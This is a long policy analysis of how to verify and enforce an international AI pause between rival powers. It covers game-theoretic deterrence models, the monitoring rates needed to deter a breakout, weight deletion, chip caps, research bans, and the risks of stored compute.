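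Governments could shorten a decision from months to days by agreeing beforehand on which findings would justify which response. Koch and colleagues recommend that the United States identify likely violations and possible responses in advance, partly because visible preparation helps deter cheating. An automatic response, however, might take effect before anyone discovers that the alarm was false, so automatic measures should be ones a government can reverse, such as suspending chip exports.

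## A model that compares the two times

A government deciding how much to spend on monitoring needs some idea of how a violator would weigh the risk of getting caught. Game theorists study this as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses how closely to watch and the other side chooses whether to obey the rules. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control problems of the 1960s. Researchers have since applied it to auditing and environmental monitoring.

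In the simplest version, a state gains G from a violation that goes unnoticed and loses L if it gets caught. It does better by complying if the probability of getting caught, p, satisfies

p > G / (G + L)

If the gain from success is three times the loss from getting caught, p has to be above 75 percent. The inspector also has to keep inspecting, because if it trusts the state and stops to save money, the state has a reason to cheat. Most of *Compliance Quantified* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996), a textbook on the mathematics of verification, covers contests over the probability of detection or the time until it happens. Its chapter *Inspector Leadership* then analyzes deterrence when the inspector credibly announces its strategy in advance.

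In a November 2026 preprint, Gan models an AI pause between two rival powers as a similar game. He first works out how long a violator would need to overtake its rival. From that he derives how much monitoring would deter a violation, and then whether both governments would be willing to pay for that monitoring.

### How a six-month lead becomes twelve months

One country in the model, the leader, has the most capable AI, and the other, the follower, is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, for example by copying its methods or training on its models' answers. Its own research advances at a rate a, and learning closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. With a gap of G, the follower's speed is

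a + δG

If the leader stops, the follower catches up after

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ months, where u = δG₀ / a

G₀ is the gap when the leader stops, and u is the follower's progress from learning divided by its progress from its own research at that moment.

Suppose the follower's own research adds one unit of capability a month, and it initially gains another 3.9 units a month by learning from the leader. At 4.9 units a month, a gap of 29.5 units is a six-month lead. But once the leader stops, the follower has less to learn as it gets closer. After six months it is still 9.2 units behind, and its speed has fallen to 2.2 units a month. Closing the rest takes another six months, mostly through its own research, so the catch-up time is 12 months, twice the original lead.

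Nobody has measured how much a real follower learns this way, so Gan solved for the value of u that makes two published estimates consistent. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. With a six-month lead, 80 percent of the follower's initial progress has to come from learning. The figure would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. It would also be 58 percent if the lead were six months and the catch-up time were nine months, so it depends heavily on two rough estimates.

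The full model also lets research speed up as compute grows and AI improves. For the catch-up time to stay at 12 months in this model, learning has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and account for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Overtaking the leader's frozen models counts as the decisive capability, so the follower's breakout time equals its catch-up time. In the main example, the leader restarts immediately, so the response window is the full 12 months.

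### The price of deterrence

Each country then chooses whether to pause or to advance in secret. Gan assigns a value of 1 to each country's survival and a value of 4 to strategic control, which the countries split equally unless one of them breaks out. The probability of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both advance. Developing AI reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2.

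| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause (C) | 90% × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond (B) | 80% × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race (R) | 60% × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances (S) | 80% × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, no matter what the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0 each, although they could have had 2.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring can change it because a country that discovers a violation will restart its own program. Restarting gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible.

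Let m be the average number of findings per month that a continuing violation would produce. The chance of at least one finding within a response window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A violator that gets caught ends up in a race, and one that doesn't gets the breakout payoff. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(B − R) / (C − R)]

ξ measures how tempting a breakout is compared with cooperation. Here it is ln(2.2 / 1.5), or 0.383. With a window of 12 months, deterrence needs about 0.032 findings a month, which gives a 32 percent chance of catching a violator in time. A violator would then have a 68 percent chance of getting 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of getting 1.0. The average is 2.5, exactly what it gets by complying.

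Each country also has to pay for the monitoring, at a cost of η for each unit of m. It will accept the agreement only if the cost is no more than its gain over a race:

m ≤ (C − R) / η

Gan sets η at 27, which limits m to 1.5 / 27, or 0.056 findings a month. An agreement can satisfy both conditions only if the response window is at least

ηξ / (C − R) = 6.89 months

If the window is shorter than this critical value, the monitoring that would deter a violator costs more than the agreement is worth.

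Iklé doubted that merely returning to the situation without an agreement would deter much cheating. In this model it can be enough, because the cheater loses the benefits of the pause. A harsher response would still help. If it lowered the violator's payoff by 1.0 more than the race alone, a 22 percent chance of getting caught would be enough to deter cheating, rather than 32 percent. Even then, good monitoring makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still each country's best reply if it expects the other to cheat.

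### Why the agreement runs out of time

Compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, though neither country may use it to improve its AI. A follower that starts cheating after two years has 16 times as much compute as it had when the pause began. Under the model's square-root rule, its own research is then four times as fast. Learning from the leader does not speed up with compute, so catch-up time falls by about half instead of three-quarters. The table shows how this affects the cost of deterrence.

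| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference switches at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Inspectors could still deter a violation after that, but the countries would refuse to pay for the monitoring required. The visible gap between the two countries' models has not changed, so it is a poor guide to how long the agreement can last.

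Gan recalculates that date under other assumptions, changing one at a time.

| Change to the main example | Shortest workable catch-up time | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.4 months | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.8 months | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 7.9 months | 14.8 |
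| The leader needs two months to restart | 8.9 months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.9 months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 5.4 months | 25.5 |

At half the monitoring cost, the agreement lasts almost all of the planned 36 months. After month 31.8, a follower would no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule. At twice the cost, the agreement fails on the first day.

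Each extra month of response time shortens the agreement by about four months, because catch-up time falls by only about a quarter of a month with each month of the pause. This is a strong reason to prepare a restart in advance. The overall speed of AI development has little effect. If full-speed progress from automated coding to AI better than human scientists took 36 months instead of 18, the date would move only from month 18.9 to month 19.1. This recalculation uses the same 12-month catch-up time, so it doesn't account for how slower progress might change the speed at which a follower catches up.

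Matched safety research makes the pause less risky without changing how fast a violator could catch up. The follower agrees to do as much safety research as the leader for as long as both comply. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe over a 36-month pause followed by a restart from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about a third. Applying the same percentage cut to the 10 percent risk in the game raises the payoff from cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. Both countries would then be willing to pay a little more for monitoring and have slightly less reason to cheat. Verifying the safety research would add to monitoring costs, but the agreement would still last longer if total monitoring costs rose by less than 27 percent. The estimated gain of nearly seven months in the agreement's duration is only suggestive, because Gan applies the percentage cut from a simulation to a risk he chose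 for the example.

### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that relies on its own research does not slow down as it approaches the leader. A follower six months behind that learned nothing from the leader would catch up in 6.0 months, which is below the critical window. With as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost. At half that cost, one could start but would last only about five months by Gan's formula for this case. At the baseline cost, an agreement could start only if the leader were at least 11.6 months ahead of a follower with equal compute.

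When the two countries also have equally capable AI, the finish line is a lead of Δ months instead of overtaking, meaning the progress that a full-speed program makes in its first Δ months. If a violator starts d months into the pause, it gains that lead after

τ = 12 × log₂[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)] months

This is Gan's formula with his growth rate filled in. The factor 2^(−d/12) reflects the yearly doubling of research capacity. If the decisive lead is 12 months, a violator that starts on the first day needs 12 months to gain it. One that starts a year later has twice the capacity and needs 7.0 months, and one that starts after two years needs 3.9 months.

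| Lead that counts as decisive | Response window at the start | Response window at month 24 | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months | Never |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 2.7 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 3.9 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 6.5 months | 22.8 |

How long equally matched countries can sustain a pause therefore depends mainly on how large a lead would be decisive, which nobody knows. A government that believed a six-month lead would be decisive would see no point in signing, while one that believed it would take an 18-month lead could accept a pause of nearly two years.

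Unequal prospects in a race also affect how long an agreement can last. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of the control in a race instead of half, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating and more reason to break out. The agreement would then last until month 10.8 instead of month 18.9, and at 60 percent it would last only until month 2.9. If the follower expected to win 55 percent, the agreement would last until month 25.7, because the follower has the shorter window for most of the pause and would have less reason to cheat.

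### Deterring a violation and being able to stop one

The monitoring in the main example is enough to deter a violator that calculates as the model assumes, but it would usually fail to catch one that cheated anyway. At 0.032 findings a month, the average wait for a finding is 31 months, longer than the 12 months the follower needs. A violation that began on the first day would succeed 68 percent of the time.

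*Applications of inspection games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an inspector who wants to deter violations and, if one happens anyway, to detect it as soon as possible and with the highest possible probability. The second aim, which one could call assurance, matters when deterrence fails. Deterrence might fail because a leader overestimates the value of a breakout, underestimates the inspectors, or cares less about catastrophe than the other side believed. The American test for arms treaties is closer to assurance than to deterrence, since it asks whether the government could detect a significant violation in time to offset it.

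To keep a violator's chance of success at or below β, the inspectors need

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

The next table applies this formula to a violation at the start of the pause and compares the result with 0.056 findings a month, the highest rate the parties would pay for.

| Highest acceptable chance of success | Findings a month needed | Compared with the most the parties would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (deterrence only) | 0.032 | 0.6 times |
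| 50% | 0.058 | 1.04 times |
| 20% | 0.134 | 2.4 times |
| 5% | 0.250 | 4.5 times |
| 1% | 0.384 | 6.9 times |

The parties would accept slightly less monitoring than they need for an even chance of stopping a violator. The monitoring needed to hold a violator's chance of success to 5 percent would impose a burden of 6.7 on each party, compared with a gain from cooperation of 1.5. A year into the pause, the same 5 percent standard would require 6.3 times as much monitoring as the parties would accept.

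Assurance is not always worth pursuing separately from deterrence. If a government is 95 percent confident that deterrence will work, the chance of a successful breakout is 5 percent of 68 percent, or about 3.4 percent. That may be tolerable if the government would only lose some influence in a breakout. It is much less tolerable if a breakout would mean permanent domination by a rival. In that case, the agreement in the main example might fail politically well before month 18.9, because legislators asked to ratify it would hear that inspectors expected to miss two violations in three.

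### How much depends on the assumptions

No one seems to have published a response to Gan's preprint yet. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulations, and says he checked all of the output. Readers can confirm the deterrence and cost conditions by hand, but the catch-up times in the main example come from the simulation. Gan calls the inputs illustrative, says the dates depend on them, and warns against treating month 18.9 as a treaty's likely lifetime.

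That warning is justified, because the dates are very sensitive to payoffs that he had to invent. If strategic control is worth 5 to each country instead of 4, the critical window rises to about 8.1 months and cooperation ends around month 14. If control is worth 3, the window falls to 4.6 months and cooperation lasts until about month 30. Raising this one payoff by a quarter therefore ends cooperation about 16 months earlier than lowering it by a quarter, and no evidence shows which value is right.

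The catastrophe risks matter just as much. The AI Futures Project used a 75 percent chance of AI takeover from full-speed development as an example. When Gan puts risks of that size into the game, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower break out than restart its own development, so monitoring cannot deter a breakout. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race is survivable enough to make the threat of restarting credible, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4. But if full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because avoiding a race is worth less. For the agreement to work, a government must fear a race enough to pay for monitoring but still be willing to restart if the other side breaks out.

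Monitoring probably costs less than the example assumes. In the example, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring at the start of the pause, slightly more than the 0.8 it would spend on developing AI. That seems implausibly high for inspectors and equipment. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) leaves the monitoring budget out of its model because it is typically negligible compared with the costs of arms and war. If monitoring an AI pause cost a tenth of the assumed amount, the parties would pay to hold a violator's chance of success to 5 percent until about month 26. However, they might not be able to buy such reliable detection while the instruments for it are still in development.

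Coe and Vaynman argue that the larger drawback of inspections is that they reveal secrets. Iraq obstructed inspectors after the Gulf War partly because it believed the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Britain resisted inspections between the world wars for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. Gan leaves this drawback out. His figure of 27 may be reasonable as a rough allowance for both money and secrets, but it could also be too low. If the figure were above 47, no agreement could start. Secrets also do not fit the formula well, because a single visit might reveal most of what a rival wants to know and further visits might add little.

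The main example seems to assume too slow a pace for the follower's own research. When the two sides have equally capable AI, the follower works at 13 percent of the leader's pace, which under the square-root rule corresponds to 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about 9 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Even if the United States had all the rest, China would have about a tenth as much as the United States, enough for 31 percent of the American pace. For a follower at 27 percent, the model gives a catch-up time of 9.1 months and an agreement that lasts until month 8.0. At 42 percent, the agreement lasts only until month 2.5. Research speed also depends on things other than compute, so this comparison is not conclusive, but it suggests that the main example overstates how long the agreement would last.

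The example differs in the other direction by assuming that the violator secretly runs its normal program with all the compute it would have used openly. This describes a state that misuses its declared data centers without being noticed. A covert project limited to hidden chips, like the one in Plan A, would be much slower, giving its rivals more time. The example also begins its pause when AI can automate machine learning engineering. Plan A would pause near the end of the model's range, at the level of top human experts, so the month counts do not apply to Plan A's five-year pause.

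Every finding in the game is true, and both countries can see it. In practice, more sensitive monitoring would also produce more false alarms, a drawback that the model leaves out. The model also gives a finding the same value whenever it arrives within the window. If a violator is caught after 11 months of work, just before it overtakes, the model assumes that the other country returns to the race with its original prospects. That may be reasonable for a leader whose research is several times as fast, but an equal that restarted so late would be almost a year behind.

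The window shrinks because compute grows steadily, and that growth may not continue. Companies that could not train better models might buy fewer chips, although customer demand could keep them buying. The AI Futures Project also warns that compute accumulated under an international agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. If the parties stopped the growth, the catch-up time in the model would stay constant and the agreement would not run out of time. The catch-up time would also be longer than 12 months, because that figure assumes that the follower's research capacity keeps growing while it catches up. Gan finds that even halving that growth lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months.

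The model's most consequential assumption is that overtaking is the decisive event. A follower that cheated throughout the 36-month pause would overtake the leader but still finish second, because once ahead it would have nobody left to learn from, while the leader would restart with 64 times its original compute. The assumption therefore requires a temporary lead to be valuable in itself, for example because the follower can use it to launch a cyberattack or extract concessions before the leader recovers. If only finishing first matters, the leader is the country to watch. In the main example, Gan fixes the leader's breakout time at 12 months. When he lets that time shrink as well as compute grows, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

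## Ways to lengthen breakout time, and what they cost

If the parties cannot detect a violation sooner, they can still try to make breakout take longer. They can leave a violator with a weaker starting model or fewer chips, or slow the research that produces better methods. Each measure also burdens the states that comply. A measure that a government can reverse overnight hardly delays an overt breakout, but one that takes years to reverse also binds honest parties that later change their minds.

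### Deleting the most capable weights

The September 2026 proposal modeled on the Iran deal would have companies destroy the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, though its author calls this a gut instinct. Deletion would set back their owners and the competitors that train on the models' answers, which the author says Chinese companies have done heavily. Deletion can't set anyone back further than the best open-weight models, which the author places six to eight months behind the best closed ones. Other estimates put the gap at about four months.

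MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, does not require existing models to be deleted. MIRI counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 that already exceeded the draft's training limit, many of them with published weights. Nobody can recall published weights, so the draft would let people keep using existing models but restrict further training of them. This would preserve services people rely on, but a violator would start from a more capable model than if existing models had been deleted.

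Deletion is also hard to verify, because a company can show inspectors that it erased one copy but can't show that no others exist. A company that kept its training data, methods and chips could also train the model again. Half a million H100s could repeat the largest known training run of 2025 in about a month. Deletion therefore gains little time unless the agreement also limits chips.

### Reducing the supply of chips

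A cap on how many chips each company may hold would slow a company that cheats, but it would do much less to slow a government, which can combine the chips of many companies. A state's breakout time therefore depends on the national total. Suppose a company at the cap would need two years to reach a decisive capability. A government that combined the chips of 100 such companies would need about three weeks by the AI Futures Project's estimate of how compute affects research speed, or ten weeks under Gan's square-root rule. The real time would be longer, because some experiments have to wait for others.

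In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, suggests a milder limit: requiring companies to use, for example, 80 percent of their compute to serve customers and 20 percent for research. His team estimates that research would then be about 3.5 times slower than if a company used all its chips for it. But a violator could reassign the chips quickly. MIRI's draft allows for a physical version of this limit, in which slow connections between chips let them run existing models but not train new ones. A violator would have to rewire the data center before training a new model.

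The draft would also let its governing council cap yearly chip production, so that parties could replace old chips and expand modestly without building a stockpile. It is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips, because a chip lasts a few years while a factory can supply a violator for much longer. The United States and China would both have to consent to any sale of this equipment between parties.

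A complete halt to chip production is more practical than it sounds, because the most advanced chips depend on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, which makes only about 60 a year at $200 million to $400 million each. But stopping ASML would not stop the machines it has already sold, so inspectors would also have to close or monitor the chip factories. Most of the advanced factories belong to TSMC in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

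Even a complete halt to chip production would not slow a violator at first, since existing chips would still work. It would prevent further growth in compute from shortening breakout time, but would lengthen breakout time only as chips wore out. Destroying the existing chips as well would have a much larger effect. MIRI thinks a country might then need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence, and that others would notice the construction.

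MIRI nevertheless decided against destroying chips, because it believes inspectors can track them and check their use, and it did not think a longer breakout time was clearly worth giving up all the benefits of AI. Tracking chips and checking their use depends on monitoring methods that are still in development. Where inspectors could not verify what chips were doing, the draft would require owners to switch them off. That would interrupt useful services almost as much as destroying the chips, but a violator could expel the inspectors and turn the chips back on within days.

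### Restricting research on better methods

If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, the largest cluster that owners may keep unmonitored must shrink at the same rate to give the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to one chip after two and a half years. MIRI uses this trend to argue for restricting research, since inspectors would otherwise eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

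The draft would restrict research on more efficient training, on training across scattered sites, and on better AI chips. Medium-sized training runs could use only approved methods. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

Whether governments could enforce this depends on how many people they would have to watch. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust to build a frontier model with a huge compute budget. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and MIRI concedes that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might develop a quite different approach to AI.

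A ban would probably end most publication and commercial work, because most researchers want to stay employed and obey the law. It would do much less to stop a small team working secretly for its own government. That team would still lose the benefit of everyone else's discoveries, and that may be the ban's main effect on it.

MIRI cites American controls on cryptography as a precedent for such restrictions, because export rules held back the private development and use of encryption until 1996. A reader of Plan A's announcement cites the same controls as a complete failure, because the ideas leaked. Both could be right if the rules delayed commercial products without containing the knowledge. A delay of several years would be valuable in a pause, but only if the leaks did not include a method that made small clusters dangerous.

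Objectors also worry about giving governments lists of researchers, registers of chips and access to training data. MIRI admits that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers. It replies that the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence it could control, as few as one to ten people might hold that control. MIRI may be right, but a government could still use inspections as a pretext for targeting dissidents. Narrow legal powers and international oversight would reduce this risk more in democracies than elsewhere.

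A government could repeal a research ban in a day, though reassembling the teams would take longer. But if an agreement begins by making all research public, as Plan A does, its members can't later make the published methods secret.

### Trading model capability against chips

Negotiators could permit a more capable model if they allowed fewer chips. The September author suggests that a pause permitting GPT-6 and N chips per holder might have about the same breakout time as one permitting only the weaker Fable 5.0 but 2N chips. The table shows the breakout times other combinations would have if both of these gave 24 months.

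| Most capable permitted model | Chips per holder | Breakout time, AI Futures Project's estimate | Breakout time, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 2N | 14 months | 17 months |
| GPT-6 | N | 24 months | 24 months |
| Fable 5.0 | 2N | 24 months | 24 months |
| Fable 5.0 | N | 41 months | 34 months |

The example works only if a violator with N chips would need 17 months to get from Fable 5.0 to GPT-6, or 10 months under the square-root rule. Both are long compared with the 24 months that remain. The author expects fully automated self-improvement within one to two years at the current pace. If a leading company needed three months to get from one model to the other, deleting GPT-6 would justify allowing only 16 to 56 percent more chips, depending on the forecast and the rule. Deleting a model does make room for more chips, but the example probably overstates how many.

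Overseers could use the same trade-off to adjust the limits later. In another of the author's examples, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20 percent more powerful than Model 7, and then someone leaks a method that makes algorithms 20 percent more efficient. The author says overseers should strongly consider deleting Model 8 and lowering the ceiling to Model 7. If someone instead published the weights of a model above the ceiling, overseers would reduce the permitted number of chips.

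Reducing the number of chips could also be the better response to the leaked method. If a 20 percent gain in efficiency is equivalent to having 20 percent more chips, cutting the cap by a sixth would cancel it, and overseers could restore the cap if the method turned out not to work. However, the cut would not affect hidden chips, and overseers could not easily offset a discovery as large as the transformer, because that would require removing 86 percent of the chips.

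Violators could start using a leaked method immediately, so speed matters. MIRI's draft would let the head of its technical body tighten limits at once in an emergency, for thirty days. After that, the tighter limits would lapse unless both the United States and China approved them. A government planning to break out could refuse, but its refusal would give the other side a warning.

### Two designs for a pause

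MIRI would stop AI development before AI can do much of its own research. Once such AI exists, inspectors have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which MIRI expects to be more invasive and perhaps impossible. Plan A would instead let AI advance slowly under joint supervision until it reaches the level of top human experts.

| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted capability | Existing models and small new ones | Rises to the level of top human experts, then pauses |
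| Chips | Inspectors track clusters above 16 H100s, and the council may cap production | The monitored stock grows greatly |
| Research on methods | Mostly banned | Public, with regulators slowing progress |
| Length | Possibly decades | In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 |
| If a party leaves | It gives a year's notice and gives up or disables its AI chips | Its rival destroys the chips built since the deal |

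Plan A allows so much more AI partly because a covert project cannot copy lawful developers' chips, and partly so that expert-level AI systems can help with alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it in a decade. He thinks a billion AI researchers, working much faster than people, might do it in a few years if they were trustworthy.

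The two designs also differ in what their supporters expect people to give up. MIRI acknowledges that its draft would forgo beneficial AI capabilities and hurt industry and financial markets. In Plan A's scenario, annual economic growth reaches about 85 percent by 2032–33, though most economists expect far slower growth. If the AI Futures Project is even partly right about growth, a low ceiling would cost far more than the revenue AI companies earn today.

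### Stored compute and the risk of a sudden breakout

Tom Davidson, who studies intelligence explosions at Forethought, objects that Plan A would make a breakdown of the agreement much more dangerous. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he estimates that the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, while regulators held back the methods for using it. Anyone who abandoned the agreement could turn that compute, which he calls dry tinder, to forbidden research. The stock of methods that developers had not yet used would also grow.

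Davidson reads the AI Futures Project as estimating that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The project's follow-up post gives a factor of six. The table applies these figures and Gan's rule to an explosion that would have taken one year without the buildup.

| Speedup from ten times more compute | Duration in 2033 | Duration in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times (Gan's rule) | 5 weeks | 4 days |
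| 5 times (Davidson) | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| 6 times (AI Futures Project) | 10 days | 7 hours |

The last column can't be taken literally, because it extends a guess about a tenfold change to a ten-thousandfold one, and because training runs and experiments take some time however many chips are available. But even five weeks is shorter than the 65 days that the Iran deal allowed for restoring sanctions, so Davidson's objection holds even if the true speedup is well below his estimate.

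In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarized, Kokotajlo said that if the deal broke down, the parties should destroy the data centers built since it began, to return the world to roughly its earlier position. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side would do this with kill switches on its rival's chips. Forethought describes two versions of this idea, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. China could send American chips regular "continue" messages, without which they would stop working, or the United States could put data centers in Mongolia, where China could reach them. Both versions rely on a threat to disable a rival's AI, as does the MAIM strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025).

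This would be much faster than an embargo, and it would not require the rival to catch up. But it would have to disable nearly all the new chips. If compute had grown a hundredfold and the switches missed 10 percent of the new chips, a violator would have 11 times the original stock, and by Davidson's figures its explosion would take about ten weeks. After ten-thousandfold growth, missing 1 percent would leave enough for an explosion in two weeks.

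In the Mongolian version, the parties would also have to build power plants. A reader of Plan A's announcement, relying on a chatbot, put the capacity of Mongolia's grid at about 2 gigawatts. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that would run about 1.5 million H100s, less than 1 percent of the world's 2029 stock in the scenario.

Destroying chips would also not completely restore the earlier position. The violator would keep its model weights, which by the mid-2030s could include those of expert-level models, and everything its researchers had learned, just as dismantling Iran's advanced centrifuges does not remove what Iran learned from them. Leaders might also hesitate to use the switches. By 2036–37 in the scenario, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs and AI does most of the work, so an attack on a rival's chips would stop much of its economy and invite a similar attack in return.

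Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, reports that another critic, Curt Tigges, shares the worry about stored compute. The AI Futures Project accepts that a version of Plan A that mainly limited compute instead of methods might address Davidson's concern and be easier to enforce. One person who worked on publishing the scenario prefers that version and guesses that in many cases it would delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. This version would weaken Plan A's protection against covert projects, because better methods would spread to them while lawful developers gained fewer chips.

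### What the leader and the follower give up

The United States would give up more of a lead than China under either design. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher at METR, supports Plan A's research transparency but says it would essentially wipe out the leading companies' intellectual property and take away much of the United States' advantage. Limits on compute would probably take away more of it. Astral Codex Ten also notes that an enforced tie favors China, because China is behind.

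Deleting the best American weights would also narrow the gap. It would put both countries further from automated research, but China would need less progress to overtake the United States. In Gan's model, where overtaking is decisive, a smaller lead shortens the follower's breakout time and makes an agreement harder to sustain. Deletion can therefore lengthen or shorten breakout time, depending on whether breakout means reaching automated research or overtaking the leader.

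China would make sacrifices too. MIRI's proposed ban on better chip manufacturing would stop Chinese companies from catching up with TSMC, and foreign inspectors would enter its data centers. Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so the United States could slow both countries by regulating its own companies first. That would reduce the risk of moving first, though the United States would still lose some of its lead if China did not follow.

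### How high to set the ceiling

Keeping AI weak and chips scarce would avoid most of the danger Davidson describes, but it would make hidden chips more valuable, just as hidden weapons matter more when permitted arsenals are small. If governments destroyed all but a million chips, a hidden stock of 100,000 would be a tenth the size of the legal stock. Investigators today cannot trace about a million chips, so they could not rule out a hidden stock of that size.

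A large lawful stock of chips offers some protection against a covert project because rivals can use it to catch up. With 20 million chips, a rival would have 200 times as many as the covert project and might work about 60 times as fast, or 14 times under Gan's rule. It could match four years of the covert project's progress in a few weeks or months. But a violator with 20 million declared chips could move just as fast in an overt breakout.

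Lowering the capability ceiling involves a similar tradeoff. It leaves a violator further to go, but may also reduce the capability needed for a decisive advantage. A hidden expert-level model would add little if everyone else had expert-level AI, but if lawful AI were no better than in 2026, it might have military or economic uses that rivals could not match for years. One Plan A author raised this possibility and did not think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

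But negotiators can set the two limits separately. They could hold the total stock of chips near its size at the start of the agreement, allowing replacements but little growth. Lawful chips would still far outnumber a small hidden stock, and breakout time would not shrink as new compute accumulated. Negotiators could also keep the capability ceiling well below the point where AI can do research without people. That would protect against both an overt breakout and a covert project, as long as a somewhat better hidden model was not decisive by itself.

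It may also be better to start with a low ceiling, because it is easier to raise than to lower. If kill switches and inspections work well for several years, the parties can permit better models. If they permit the models first and the safeguards fail, they may be unable to recover stolen weights or make published methods secret again. But with weaker models, people would have to do more of the alignment research themselves. If that made the pause last decades, a covert project would have that long to finish.
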